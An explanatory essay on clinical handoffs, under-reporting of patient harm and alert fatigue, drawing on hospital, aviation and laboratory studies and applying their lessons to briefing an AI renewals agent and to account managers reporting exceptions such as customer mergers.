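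Osman and colleagues observed handoffs at a hospital in Sudan in three rounds between 2023 and 2025. After the first round, the hospital ran workshops and put up checklists. Summary statements rose from 11% of handoffs to 93%, but the share in which the receiver summarised what they had heard fell from 38% to 3%. That share reached 88% only in the third round, after more training. The researchers suggest that junior staff may hesitate to repeat or question a senior doctor's instructions. They did not measure whether patients did better.

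The most recent study, *When teamwork is not enough* (Kim, 2026), analysed staff surveys from 394 hospital units. Teamwork was more strongly linked to good handoffs in units that regularly reviewed their own work and tried to stop problems from recurring. The difference was modest, and all the ratings came from the same survey, so staff in a happy unit may have given high marks to everything. Still, the hospitals with lasting gains were the ones that kept training, observing or coaching people.

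### Does miscommunication cause 80% of serious errors?

Articles about handoffs often cite an 80% figure for medical errors, which Huber and colleagues give in two forms. They write in their summary that miscommunication accounts for up to 80% of preventable medical errors, but in their introduction that ineffective handoffs are responsible for 80% of serious ones. The second claim is much stronger, because many miscommunications, such as a nurse mishearing a dose in the middle of a shift, have nothing to do with handoffs.

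A better-documented figure comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. According to Starmer and colleagues, it identified communication errors as a contributing cause in about two thirds of sentinel events, the most serious adverse events in hospitals. Hospitals report these events voluntarily, so the reports are not a random sample of errors. Huber and colleagues repeat the figure but say that handoffs were responsible for the events, rather than that communication errors in general contributed to them. Similar misquotation may have inflated the 80% figure.

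Even the two-thirds figure is hard to interpret without a base rate. If the most important fact fails to get through in 60% of ordinary handoffs, as it did in Chicago, investigators could find a miscommunication before more than half of serious events even if handoffs never caused any. They would need to know how often communication failed for patients who came to no harm.

The nine-hospital study gives a more useful estimate because it measured how medical errors changed when hospitals changed their handoffs. If I-PASS caused the whole 23% fall in errors, better handoffs can prevent at least that share. Perfect handoffs might prevent more, but none of these studies supports a figure near 80%.

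### Briefing an agent instead of a colleague

An account manager who briefs an agent, like one who briefs a colleague, knows too much to judge how clear the briefing is. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* concludes that its results apply directly to one-way messages such as emails and notes, and most briefings for agents are one-way messages.

An agent has some advantages over a person when receiving a briefing. It can reread the briefing at every step, while a doctor on a night shift has to remember a conversation from hours earlier. If several agents handle a case in turn, the software can give each one the original text, much like the typed sheet in the nursing experiment. An agent can also summarise every briefing it receives without getting bored or feeling awkward in front of a senior colleague. It can ask questions too, but tests by Huang and colleagues suggest that it often won't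 unless its builders encourage it to.

The agent also misses a lot. An incoming intern can hear the worry in a colleague's voice and can go to the patient's bed and see that something is wrong, but the agent has only the text. If the account manager writes that the finance director "was fine about the outages in the end", the agent can't hear the tone that might tell a colleague the director was furious for a month. The interns also had similar training and worked on the same ward, so they could fill in much that nobody said.

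A summary from the receiver can reveal a misunderstanding but not an omission. If the account manager forgets to mention the promise to hold the wholesaler's price, the agent will repeat the briefing accurately and the account manager will confirm it. Contingency planning is more likely to bring out the promise, because a question such as "What might this customer object to?" makes the sender think about the case again. A briefing format for agents could include such questions.

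A language model could also draft the briefing. In 2010, Arora told UChicago Medicine that computers could not yet take over successful communication. Models can now write a fluent summary of a long customer history, and they could probably cut much of the irrelevant detail that the doctors in Geneva included. But a draft based on the CRM would leave out the promise about the price. The account manager would still have to read the draft and notice the gap, which may be harder when the draft looks complete.

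## How often do people report the exceptions they see?

A briefing takes place when someone passes on a case, but an exception can come up at any time, often while the person who hears about it is busy with something else. For it to reach the agent, that person has to notice it, recognise that it matters to the agent's work and report it. Auditors who compared staff reports with patients' records in US hospitals found that staff had reported only about one in seven of the events that harmed patients. Staff apparently didn't think of most of the rest as something to report.

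### Noticing something rare

Most customer calls contain no exception, and people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied the share of images that contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images had one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

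Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. When targets are rare, people answer more quickly and sometimes say "no" even though they know they have seen a target. People caught these mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer. By analogy, an account manager who lets a remark about a merger go by might realise a moment later and return to it.

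Haste probably isn't the whole explanation. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find rare targets was mixing in bursts of searches where targets were common and people got feedback, but this also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers. Mitroff later co-wrote *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which used millions of searches from a phone game about airport security and found that players were very bad at spotting the rarest items.

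People may miss rare things largely because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times each. The T was present 10% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four searches, people reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, which tended to happen more in the group with rare targets. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the target explained little more. They still think rarity has some effect of its own, because statistical models that left it out were usually only slightly better than those that included it.

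The experiment in *How did I miss that?* is the one most like an account manager's situation. It imitates the way radiologists miss problems they weren't looking for. Twelve people searched for specific targets and also for anything that belonged to certain broad categories. When the broad kind made up a fifth of all targets, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific ones. When the two kinds were equally common, people missed 23% of the broad kind and 9% of the specific kind. An account manager on a call about an unpaid invoice is listening for something specific, the payment date, whereas "anything that might affect the renewal" is a very broad category.

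These percentages don't apply to phone calls, because a merger is more memorable than a letter T and a conversation lasts longer than a glance at a screen. But the people in these experiments knew what to look for, while an account manager who hasn't heard that mergers matter isn't looking for them.

### Checking hospital reports against patients' records

To measure how many exceptions go unreported, someone has to find them without relying on the reports. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits government health programmes, has done this twice. The first study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for older people.

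1. Screening. Nurses searched the patients' records for signs of harm. The auditors also picked out patients who had a new diagnosis that was not present on arrival, or who were back in hospital within 30 days.
2. Medical review. Physicians read the records of the 420 cases that this produced and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.
3. Comparison. The auditors described each event to the hospital and asked whether its incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them, or 14%.

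Staff were no better at reporting serious harm. They reported 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. They did report every fall, which hospitals often train them to do, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters.

The true share may be somewhat higher than 14%, because hospitals answered two years later and may have lost some reports or withheld them for fear of being sued. The physicians also counted harm that nobody could have prevented, so the 14% is not the share of medical errors that staff report.

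HHS OIG asked the hospital to explain each unreported event. Administrators answered, rather than the staff who had cared for the patient, so the explanations are partly guesswork.

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% |
| Staff commonly report this kind of event, but didn't this time | 25% |
| Staff probably didn't see the event as reportable | 62% |
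| – They could see no error | 12% |
| – It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| – It did little harm, or staff put the harm right | 11% |
| – It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| – It happens often | 8% |
| – Symptoms appeared after the patient had left | 5% |
| – The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| – No reason given | 2% |

The 62% includes some events that staff had no chance to notice, such as those whose symptoms appeared after the patient went home. In most of the other cases, staff had probably seen what happened but thought it was normal or didn't matter. For the 25%, administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would report the event.

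For the kinds of event that staff knew to report, they reported only about 36% (40 of roughly 112). HHS OIG calculated that if they had reported all of those, the share of all events reported would have risen from 14% to 38%. If they had instead recognised every event but still reported 36% of them, the share would have been 36%. Fixing recognition alone would therefore have helped about as much as fixing reporting alone, and either way more than 60% of events would still have gone unreported.

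### Have hospitals improved since then?

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that hospitals had failed to capture 49% of harm events among patients who left hospital in October 2018, compared with 86% in the first study. The first study covered incident reporting systems, but the second also included other surveillance systems, so an event could count as captured even if no member of staff had reported it. The drop therefore doesn't show a large improvement in reporting, although some of the coverage treats it as one.

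Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. If hospitals named only one method per event, staff reports account for at most 6% of the captured events, or about 6 of the 266 events for which hospitals answered. The true number could be higher if hospitals named several methods for some events. Still, hospitals may have improved mainly by relying less on people to report events.

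The 49% also leaves out the 16% of events for which HHS OIG couldn't tell whether the hospital had captured them. Hospitals definitely captured 94 of the 266 events, or 35%. They answered the survey in 2023, five years after the events, which may explain some of the uncertainty.

The reasons for not reporting were similar to those in the first study. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and couldn't distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. Reporting was not standard practice for 16%. Hospitals said only 8% of the missed events were ones their systems should have caught.

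Some of this comes from different definitions of harm. BenefitsPRO (2025) quotes HHS OIG as counting all harm from medical care "regardless of preventability, severity or cause", but many hospitals used a narrower definition. A nurse who didn't report a known side effect may have been following the hospital's rules. Similarly, an account manager can do everything the company has asked and still not tell the agent something it needs.

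A hospital may record an event without telling others who need to know. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 recorded events to federal or state authorities but reported only 5. In one case, staff thought a patient had arrived with a gut infection that had actually developed more than three days after admission. Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate. An earlier HHS OIG study, quoted in Relias Media's *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, attributed the low number of reports that states received mainly to hospitals not identifying events.

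Some staff may keep quiet because they expect reporting to change nothing. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) cites research by Ethan Burris that found two main reasons employees don't speak up, fear and futility. It argues that the 2025 findings point more to futility. Of the 48 captured events with enough information, hospitals investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to changes. Futility is a plausible explanation, but the reasons in the findings came from the hospitals, which are unlikely to tell a federal auditor that their staff are afraid.

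### Why pilots report more

Aviation has done better at getting people to report problems. NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send it roughly 100,000 reports a year about mistakes, near misses and hazards.

The system protects people who report. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People also get feedback, because NASA warns the industry about hazards and publishes extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter. Reporting is fairly easy too, because the form is short and a pilot doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed.

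The waiver gives pilots a personal reason to report, like the direct benefit Grudin recommended for office software. It probably also skews reports towards events where someone fears a penalty.

A large number of reports doesn't show that reporting is complete, because nobody knows how many events there were. In the HHS OIG interviews, 10 of 34 hospital administrators said their data could be hard to interpret. For example, an increase in reports might mean that more patients were harmed or that staff were reporting more of the harm. Airlines can check some events, such as hard landings, against data that aircraft record automatically, but they have no such check when a pilot misreads a chart and corrects the mistake before it matters.

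Confidentiality alone may not be enough for hospitals to learn from each other's reports. US hospitals can send confidential reports to Patient Safety Organizations, which analyse them and send back recommendations. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that the programme had "fallen short" in helping hospitals learn from each other nationally.

An account manager has little reason to fear reporting a merger, so feedback and an easy form would probably help more than protection would. But if the account manager had no authority to promise to hold the wholesaler's price, reporting that promise to the agent would mean putting a breach of the pricing rules in writing.

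### Does reporting get worse once an agent does the work?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that when a company automates people's jobs but keeps them on to deal with problems, automation removes the practice they need. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Skills fade when people don't use them, so an operator who has watched an automatic system for years may no longer be good at running the plant by hand. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills operators had learned on manual controls, and that the next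 generation wouldn't have those skills.

An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. Watching a screen all day doesn't give the same understanding. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they mean.

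Bainbridge noted that operators notice odd changes in the variables they use in their own work, but may be poor at noticing changes in other variables. An account manager who prepares quotes has to think about contacts, prices and licences. Once an agent prepares the quotes, the account manager no longer works with those facts and may miss changes in them.

Bainbridge's paper supports its argument with other people's studies rather than a test of its own. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, used case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

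Some of the best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

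A fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the true fall could be between about 1.5 and 10.5 points. But the researchers did not assign doctors at random to start using AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, and so looked less carefully when it was off. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

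The study supports Bainbridge's general worry but is weaker evidence about sales or support. An account manager can still talk to customers as often as before and may hear about just as many exceptions. The bigger risk is probably that they won't recognize them. Someone who joined after the agent took over may never have prepared a renewal, so they may not know how a merger affects a quote, as someone who prepared renewals for years would.

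An agent could also improve reporting by giving staff more time for it, or by asking about exceptions before each renewal. No study seems to have counted exception reports before and after an agent takes over a job, so the overall effect is uncertain. If the company changes nothing else, reporting seems more likely to get worse than better, because staff will know less about what the agent needs and will no longer face the consequences themselves, as with a wrong contact in the CRM.

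### A merger that never reaches the agent

Suppose the flooring wholesaler is about to merge with a tile distributor that is also a customer of the software company. In February, someone at the wholesaler mentions the merger at the end of a call about a login problem. The agent uses the CRM's "parent company" field to decide whether two customers should get a joint contract with a volume discount.

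The account manager may well notice the news, since a merger is unusual and interesting, but is less likely to connect it with the CRM. The parent company field has been blank for years because nobody needed it, and nobody has told the account managers that the agent now relies on it. When the account manager prepared the quotes, the question of combining the two contracts would have come up anyway. Now that the agent prepares them, the account manager might mention the merger to a colleague but no longer has a task that would raise the question.

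Even if the account manager realises that the agent should know about the merger, it seems sensible to wait until it's official. The tile distributor also has its own account manager, who might be expected to update the CRM. Each account manager could leave the update to the other, as administrators suspected hospital staff of doing.

On 1 April the agent finds the field blank and starts an ordinary renewal for the wholesaler. Later it does the same for the tile distributor. The merged company receives two quotes with no volume discount, and its finance director has to point out that both are for the same business.

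If 50 of the software company's 1,000 customers merge or change owners in a year, and account managers report these changes at the 14% rate from the 2012 hospital study, the CRM will include only 7 of them. A sales manager who looks there will see no sign of the other 43. The 14% rate is only an illustration, since mergers are easier to notice than many kinds of medical harm.

The company could estimate how many changes are missing by checking a second source, as HHS OIG did. It could take a random sample of 100 customers, look up their owners in public company registers and count how many of the changes are in the CRM. With only about 5 changes expected, the estimate would be very rough, so it would be better to check all 1,000 customers if software can do the lookup. The company should also ask account managers about the missing changes, because those who never heard about a merger need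 a different remedy from those who heard but didn't know that the agent used the field.

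## Why do people ignore alerts?

If staff don't report an exception, software can prompt them for it, as the renewals agent does when it alerts an account manager to a contact who hasn't replied. But people dismiss most of the alerts they get, at least in hospitals, where researchers have counted them. A doctor who prescribes a drug on a computer may see a warning that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can follow the warning or override it, that is, dismiss it without doing what it recommends.

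*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Only nine of the papers gave numbers, according to *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), a thesis that reprints the review. Doctors at one hospital overrode only 27% of the most serious overdose warnings, which is below that range.

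Recent figures tend to be near or above the top of that range. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) found in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that staff at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023. Staff there overrode 81.3% of all alerts that interrupt the user. Staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million medication alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022).

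The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts as they receive many, most of them unhelpful. But people are often right to dismiss an alert, so a high override rate doesn't show that they are tired or careless.

### When an override is the right choice

Researchers estimate how often doctors are right to override alerts by asking pharmacists or doctors to check a sample of overrides against the patients' charts. They might judge an override appropriate if the patient had already taken the drug safely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

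The reasons people ignore alerts depend heavily on the kind of alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covers drug interaction alerts in primary care. Doctors overrode 60% of them, and reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers alerts about drugs that may be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of those, but reviewers judged only 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate.

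If the samples were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19 of every 100 interaction alerts (0.60 × 0.318) and 55 of every 100 kidney alerts (0.782 × 0.706), a much wider gap than the one between the override rates of 60% and 78%. The true numbers may be lower, at least for interaction alerts, because Slight and colleagues sampled from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

Inappropriate overrides seem to put patients at greater risk. In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues describe, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Some of that gap may come from the method, since a reviewer who sees a potential injury in the chart has a reason to call the override inappropriate.

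In Alabama, the doctors were probably right to ignore most of the allergy alerts. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug listed as an allergy, and the others were for related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. That figure overstates how many alerts were needless, because an earlier dose may have caused the allergic reaction. But in 52% of cases, the patient had received the drug after the allergy was recorded, which is better evidence that they could tolerate it.

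The doctors don't seem to have been judging each case, though. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had taken the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions. A doctor who dismisses every alert will be right whenever an alert is wrong, even without knowing anything about the patient.

The reasons doctors give for dismissing alerts don't help much either. The most common one in Alabama was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but physicians told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Similarly, when an account manager dismisses an agent's alert about a silent contact, the dismissal doesn't show whether they checked that the contact is still right or just wanted the message to go away.

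Outdated records cause some of the false alarms. In Khan and Schnipper's *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), staff at a Boston hospital described patients whose records listed an opioid allergy because the drug had once made them itch. An allergy warning came up with every new opioid order. Another clinician had seen allergy alerts for drugs a patient had taken six times during the same hospital stay, because nobody had updated the record. Leaving records uncorrected can therefore lead people to ignore the alerts based on them.

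### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when the problem it looks for is rare. If 10 of 1,000 cases have a real problem, a check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other cases will raise 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones.

1. Real problems flagged: 90% of 10 is 9.
2. False alarms: 10% of 990 is 99.
3. Total alerts: 9 + 99 = 108, of which 9, or about 8%, are real.

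Someone who opens one of these alerts has a one in twelve chance of finding a problem. Psychologists call that chance the alert's positive predictive value, and it depends on both the check and the base rate of problems. The table uses the same check throughout.

| Cases with a real problem, out of 1,000 | Alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 10 | 108 | 8% |
| 50 | 140 | 32% |
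| 100 | 180 | 50% |
| 500 | 500 | 90% |

When problems are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are real much more than catching more of the problems does. If the check caught all 10 problems instead of 9, that share would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the other cases instead of 10%, there would be about 19 alerts, and nearly half would be real.

Ignoring most of the 108 alerts can be reasonable. If each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes nine hours, or one hour for each real problem found. That is a good use of time if the typical problem would lose a customer, but not if it is a misspelt street name that takes a minute to fix later.

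Ignoring alerts is also dangerous, because nine of the ten real problems are among the 108 flagged cases and only one is among the 892 without an alert. Someone who dismisses every alert misses those nine problems, while the company may believe that it has a working safeguard.

If one in twelve of these alerts is real, a person who ignores ten in a row has about a 42% chance of missing nothing ((11/12)¹⁰), and may wrongly conclude that it's safe to keep ignoring them. The account manager also does the checking, while the company bears most of the cost of a lost renewal, as with the office software that Grudin described.

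### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In the laboratory, most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. The rest responded to all the alarms or none.

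Matching works badly if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone answers 25 at random. On average, about 6 of those will be true and 19 false, and the person will ignore the other 19 true alarms. That makes 62 or 63 correct decisions out of 100, compared with 75 for someone who ignores every alarm. If missing a problem is far worse than making an unnecessary check, it's better to answer every alarm.

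The agent's alerts about silent contacts are a little less reliable than the worst alarms in that experiment. Of the 240 alerts in the earlier example, 50 (21%) were worth reading. If account managers answered a random 21% of the alerts, they would find only about 10 of the 50 wrong contacts.

People do better when they can check whether an alarm is true. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments in which 256 people did a quality control task with the help of an alarm while also working on other tasks. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. When people couldn't check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most of them left a significant number unanswered, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

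The effect was much smaller when people could check an alarm against the underlying data, even though checking took time away from another task. This result held when checking took more work, but it changed when people were given an additional task. These were laboratory tasks in which a missed alarm harmed nobody, so people at work may behave differently.

Air traffic controllers use software that raises an alert when two aircraft seem likely to get too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 of these alerts, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

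The study covered only five centres, according to *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), by the same team, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result fits the experiments by Manzey and colleagues. Controllers are already watching the aircraft on radar, so they can judge an alert independently, and more than half of the alerts were true.

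Other aviation alerts are much less reliable, and controllers may not respond to them as well. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of warnings about low-flying aircraft were a nuisance at the US centres that handle planes between airports. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system as false.

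An account manager who knows the flooring wholesaler can tell that the alert is real from the name of the purchasing manager who left, much as a controller can check an alert against a radar screen. A new account manager would have to phone the wholesaler to find out, and may not bother if the last four alerts were false.

### More reminders, fewer responses

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested what makes clinicians accept fewer alerts. It analysed three and a half years of records from a network of health centres in and around New York, covering 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners), about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The reminders recommended care such as a vaccine or a cancer screening test, usually when the clinician opened a patient's record. The drug alerts warned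 of allergies and interactions.

The typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. For the typical clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats of ones they had already seen for the same patient that year.

Acceptance was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Both are relative changes, so 30% lower than 20% is 14%. The table shows what the first result would mean for a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit, close to the average for the typical clinician.

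| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41 |
| 2 | 29% | 57 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 10% | 49 |

If extra reminders cause the fall, a fourth reminder takes up so much attention that clinicians act on fewer reminders in total than they did with three.

But the study compared clinicians with each other and didn't change the number of reminders anyone received. Some clinicians may get more reminders because their patients are sicker, and may have good reasons to put routine care aside. Accepting few reminders could also cause clinicians to receive more of them, and more repeats, because an ignored reminder will probably come back at the next visit. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later repeats of it 88% of the time.

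Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit the idea that every extra alert wears people down. Ancker and colleagues suspect that something they didn't measure explains this, such as patients taking many drugs.

Workload seemed to make no difference. Clinicians who saw more patients than the median accepted 20.7% of reminders, compared with 21.7% for those who saw fewer. However, the researchers measured workload by the number of patients and visits in a year, so someone who works two frantic days a week would count as less busy than someone who works five calm ones. Time pressure may still matter. Junior doctors in recent interviews said they paid less attention to alerts when they were rushed, and the extra task in the alarm experiments also affected how people responded.

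### Overload or desensitisation?

Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations of alert fatigue. The first is overload, in which people doing complicated work receive so many alerts that they can't tell which are useful. The second is desensitisation, in which people respond well to a new alert but less and less as they get used to it.

Overload and desensitisation call for different remedies. If staff are overloaded, a company should remove uninformative alerts and simplify the work. If they have become desensitised to a particular alert, it should retire that alert or change its appearance so that people notice it again. Changing how alerts look could make things worse for an overloaded clinician, who would have more colours and layouts to interpret.

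The researchers followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each to look for desensitisation. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the flu season. Acceptance of two others slowly rose and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

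By contrast, doctors responded less over time in a 2012 experiment by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite. The alerts asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% at first to about 35% after 36 weeks.

The difference may come from what the alerts prompted doctors to do. A vaccine helps the patient in the room, but recruiting for a trial is extra work that mainly benefits the researchers. Doctors may also have learned that few of the flagged patients were suitable. A fall in responses for that reason would look the same in the data as desensitisation, but it would need a different remedy, because changing an alert's colour doesn't improve its suggestions.

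Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. The clinicians in New York were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so they may have grown used to alerts before the new ones appeared. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* by Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, some of whom described becoming desensitised. One said that new colours and fonts don't help for long, because after an alert has popped up 20 times in a day "you just stop paying attention to it". Another said that making a mistake restored their attention, but only for a while.

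There is somewhat more evidence for overload, but it isn't consistent. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts, then 86% after it removed irrelevant ones. They also cite a trial of public health messages in which people's odds of remembering the content fell by 41% with each additional message per week. But van der Sijs and colleagues saw no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden in the studies they reviewed. In the Australian interviews, doctors complained about volume only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once.

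This suggests that the number of alerts matters less than how many of them give people new information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes an encouraging example, in which software warned prescribers when a patient's genes affected how the body breaks down certain painkillers. A doctor can't tell this by looking at the patient. Prescribers accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, and acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024.

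Prescribers also seem to have considered each patient's history. They accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before and, judging from the study's totals, about 96% of the rest. In Alabama, by contrast, a patient's earlier use of a drug made almost no difference to how often doctors overrode the alert. There were also far fewer genetic alerts, only a few hundred a year, so this comparison can't separate the effect of better information from that of fewer interruptions.

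Nurse practitioners in New York were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups' patients. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may learn more from the alerts because they have had less training in pharmacology. If so, the agent's alerts should be most useful to account managers who have just taken over a customer, though these managers will also find the alerts harder to check.

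### The wrong moment or the wrong person

Staff may dismiss a correct alert because it arrives while they are trying to do something else. One Australian doctor described alerts about resuscitation plans that appeared when the doctor opened a patient's chart "with a very specific goal". The doctor dismissed the alert to pursue that goal. A clinician in Boston said alerts would be better in the afternoon, because that's when staff write their notes.

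Moving an alert to a better time isn't always easy. A doctor who helps design alerts at the Boston hospital gave the example of a critical test result that nobody has acknowledged for five days. A warning when the patient is about to go home comes too late, but the doctor said the better moments earlier in the stay were already noisy.

The renewals agent alerts the account manager when a quote has gone unanswered for ten days, whatever the account manager is doing. If the alert arrives during a call with another customer, the account manager may dismiss it and never return to it. The agent could instead add its question to a list that the account manager reads each morning, but a question that needs an answer the same day might then wait too long.

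Alerts also go to people who don't see the problem as theirs. The Australian doctors paid less attention to alerts that went to a whole team. One said, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". They also clicked through warnings about drugs that a senior colleague had told them to prescribe, since the decision wasn't theirs to change. In Boston, a clinician complained about having to respond to an alert about antiseptic wipes when a nurse could have ordered them.

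Personal responsibility can make people welcome alerts. One Australian doctor was "always very grateful" for alerts about the medicines patients take home, because a mistake could be disastrous and the doctor would be legally responsible. So if the agent needs to know about the wholesaler's merger, it would probably do better to ask one of the two account managers by name.

New staff also copy their colleagues. One doctor recalled watching others dismiss alerts with "Skip, skip, skip", which taught newcomers to see them as an inconvenience. Similarly, a new account manager could learn to ignore the agent's alerts in the first week without ever having seen a false alarm from it.

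The interviews are good evidence of how alerts can fail but not of how often each failure happens. All 20 Australian doctors volunteered, and three already knew the interviewer. In Boston, Khan and Schnipper emailed about 444 clinicians, got four replies, and then found others through personal recommendations. People with strong opinions about alerts are more likely to respond to such an invitation.

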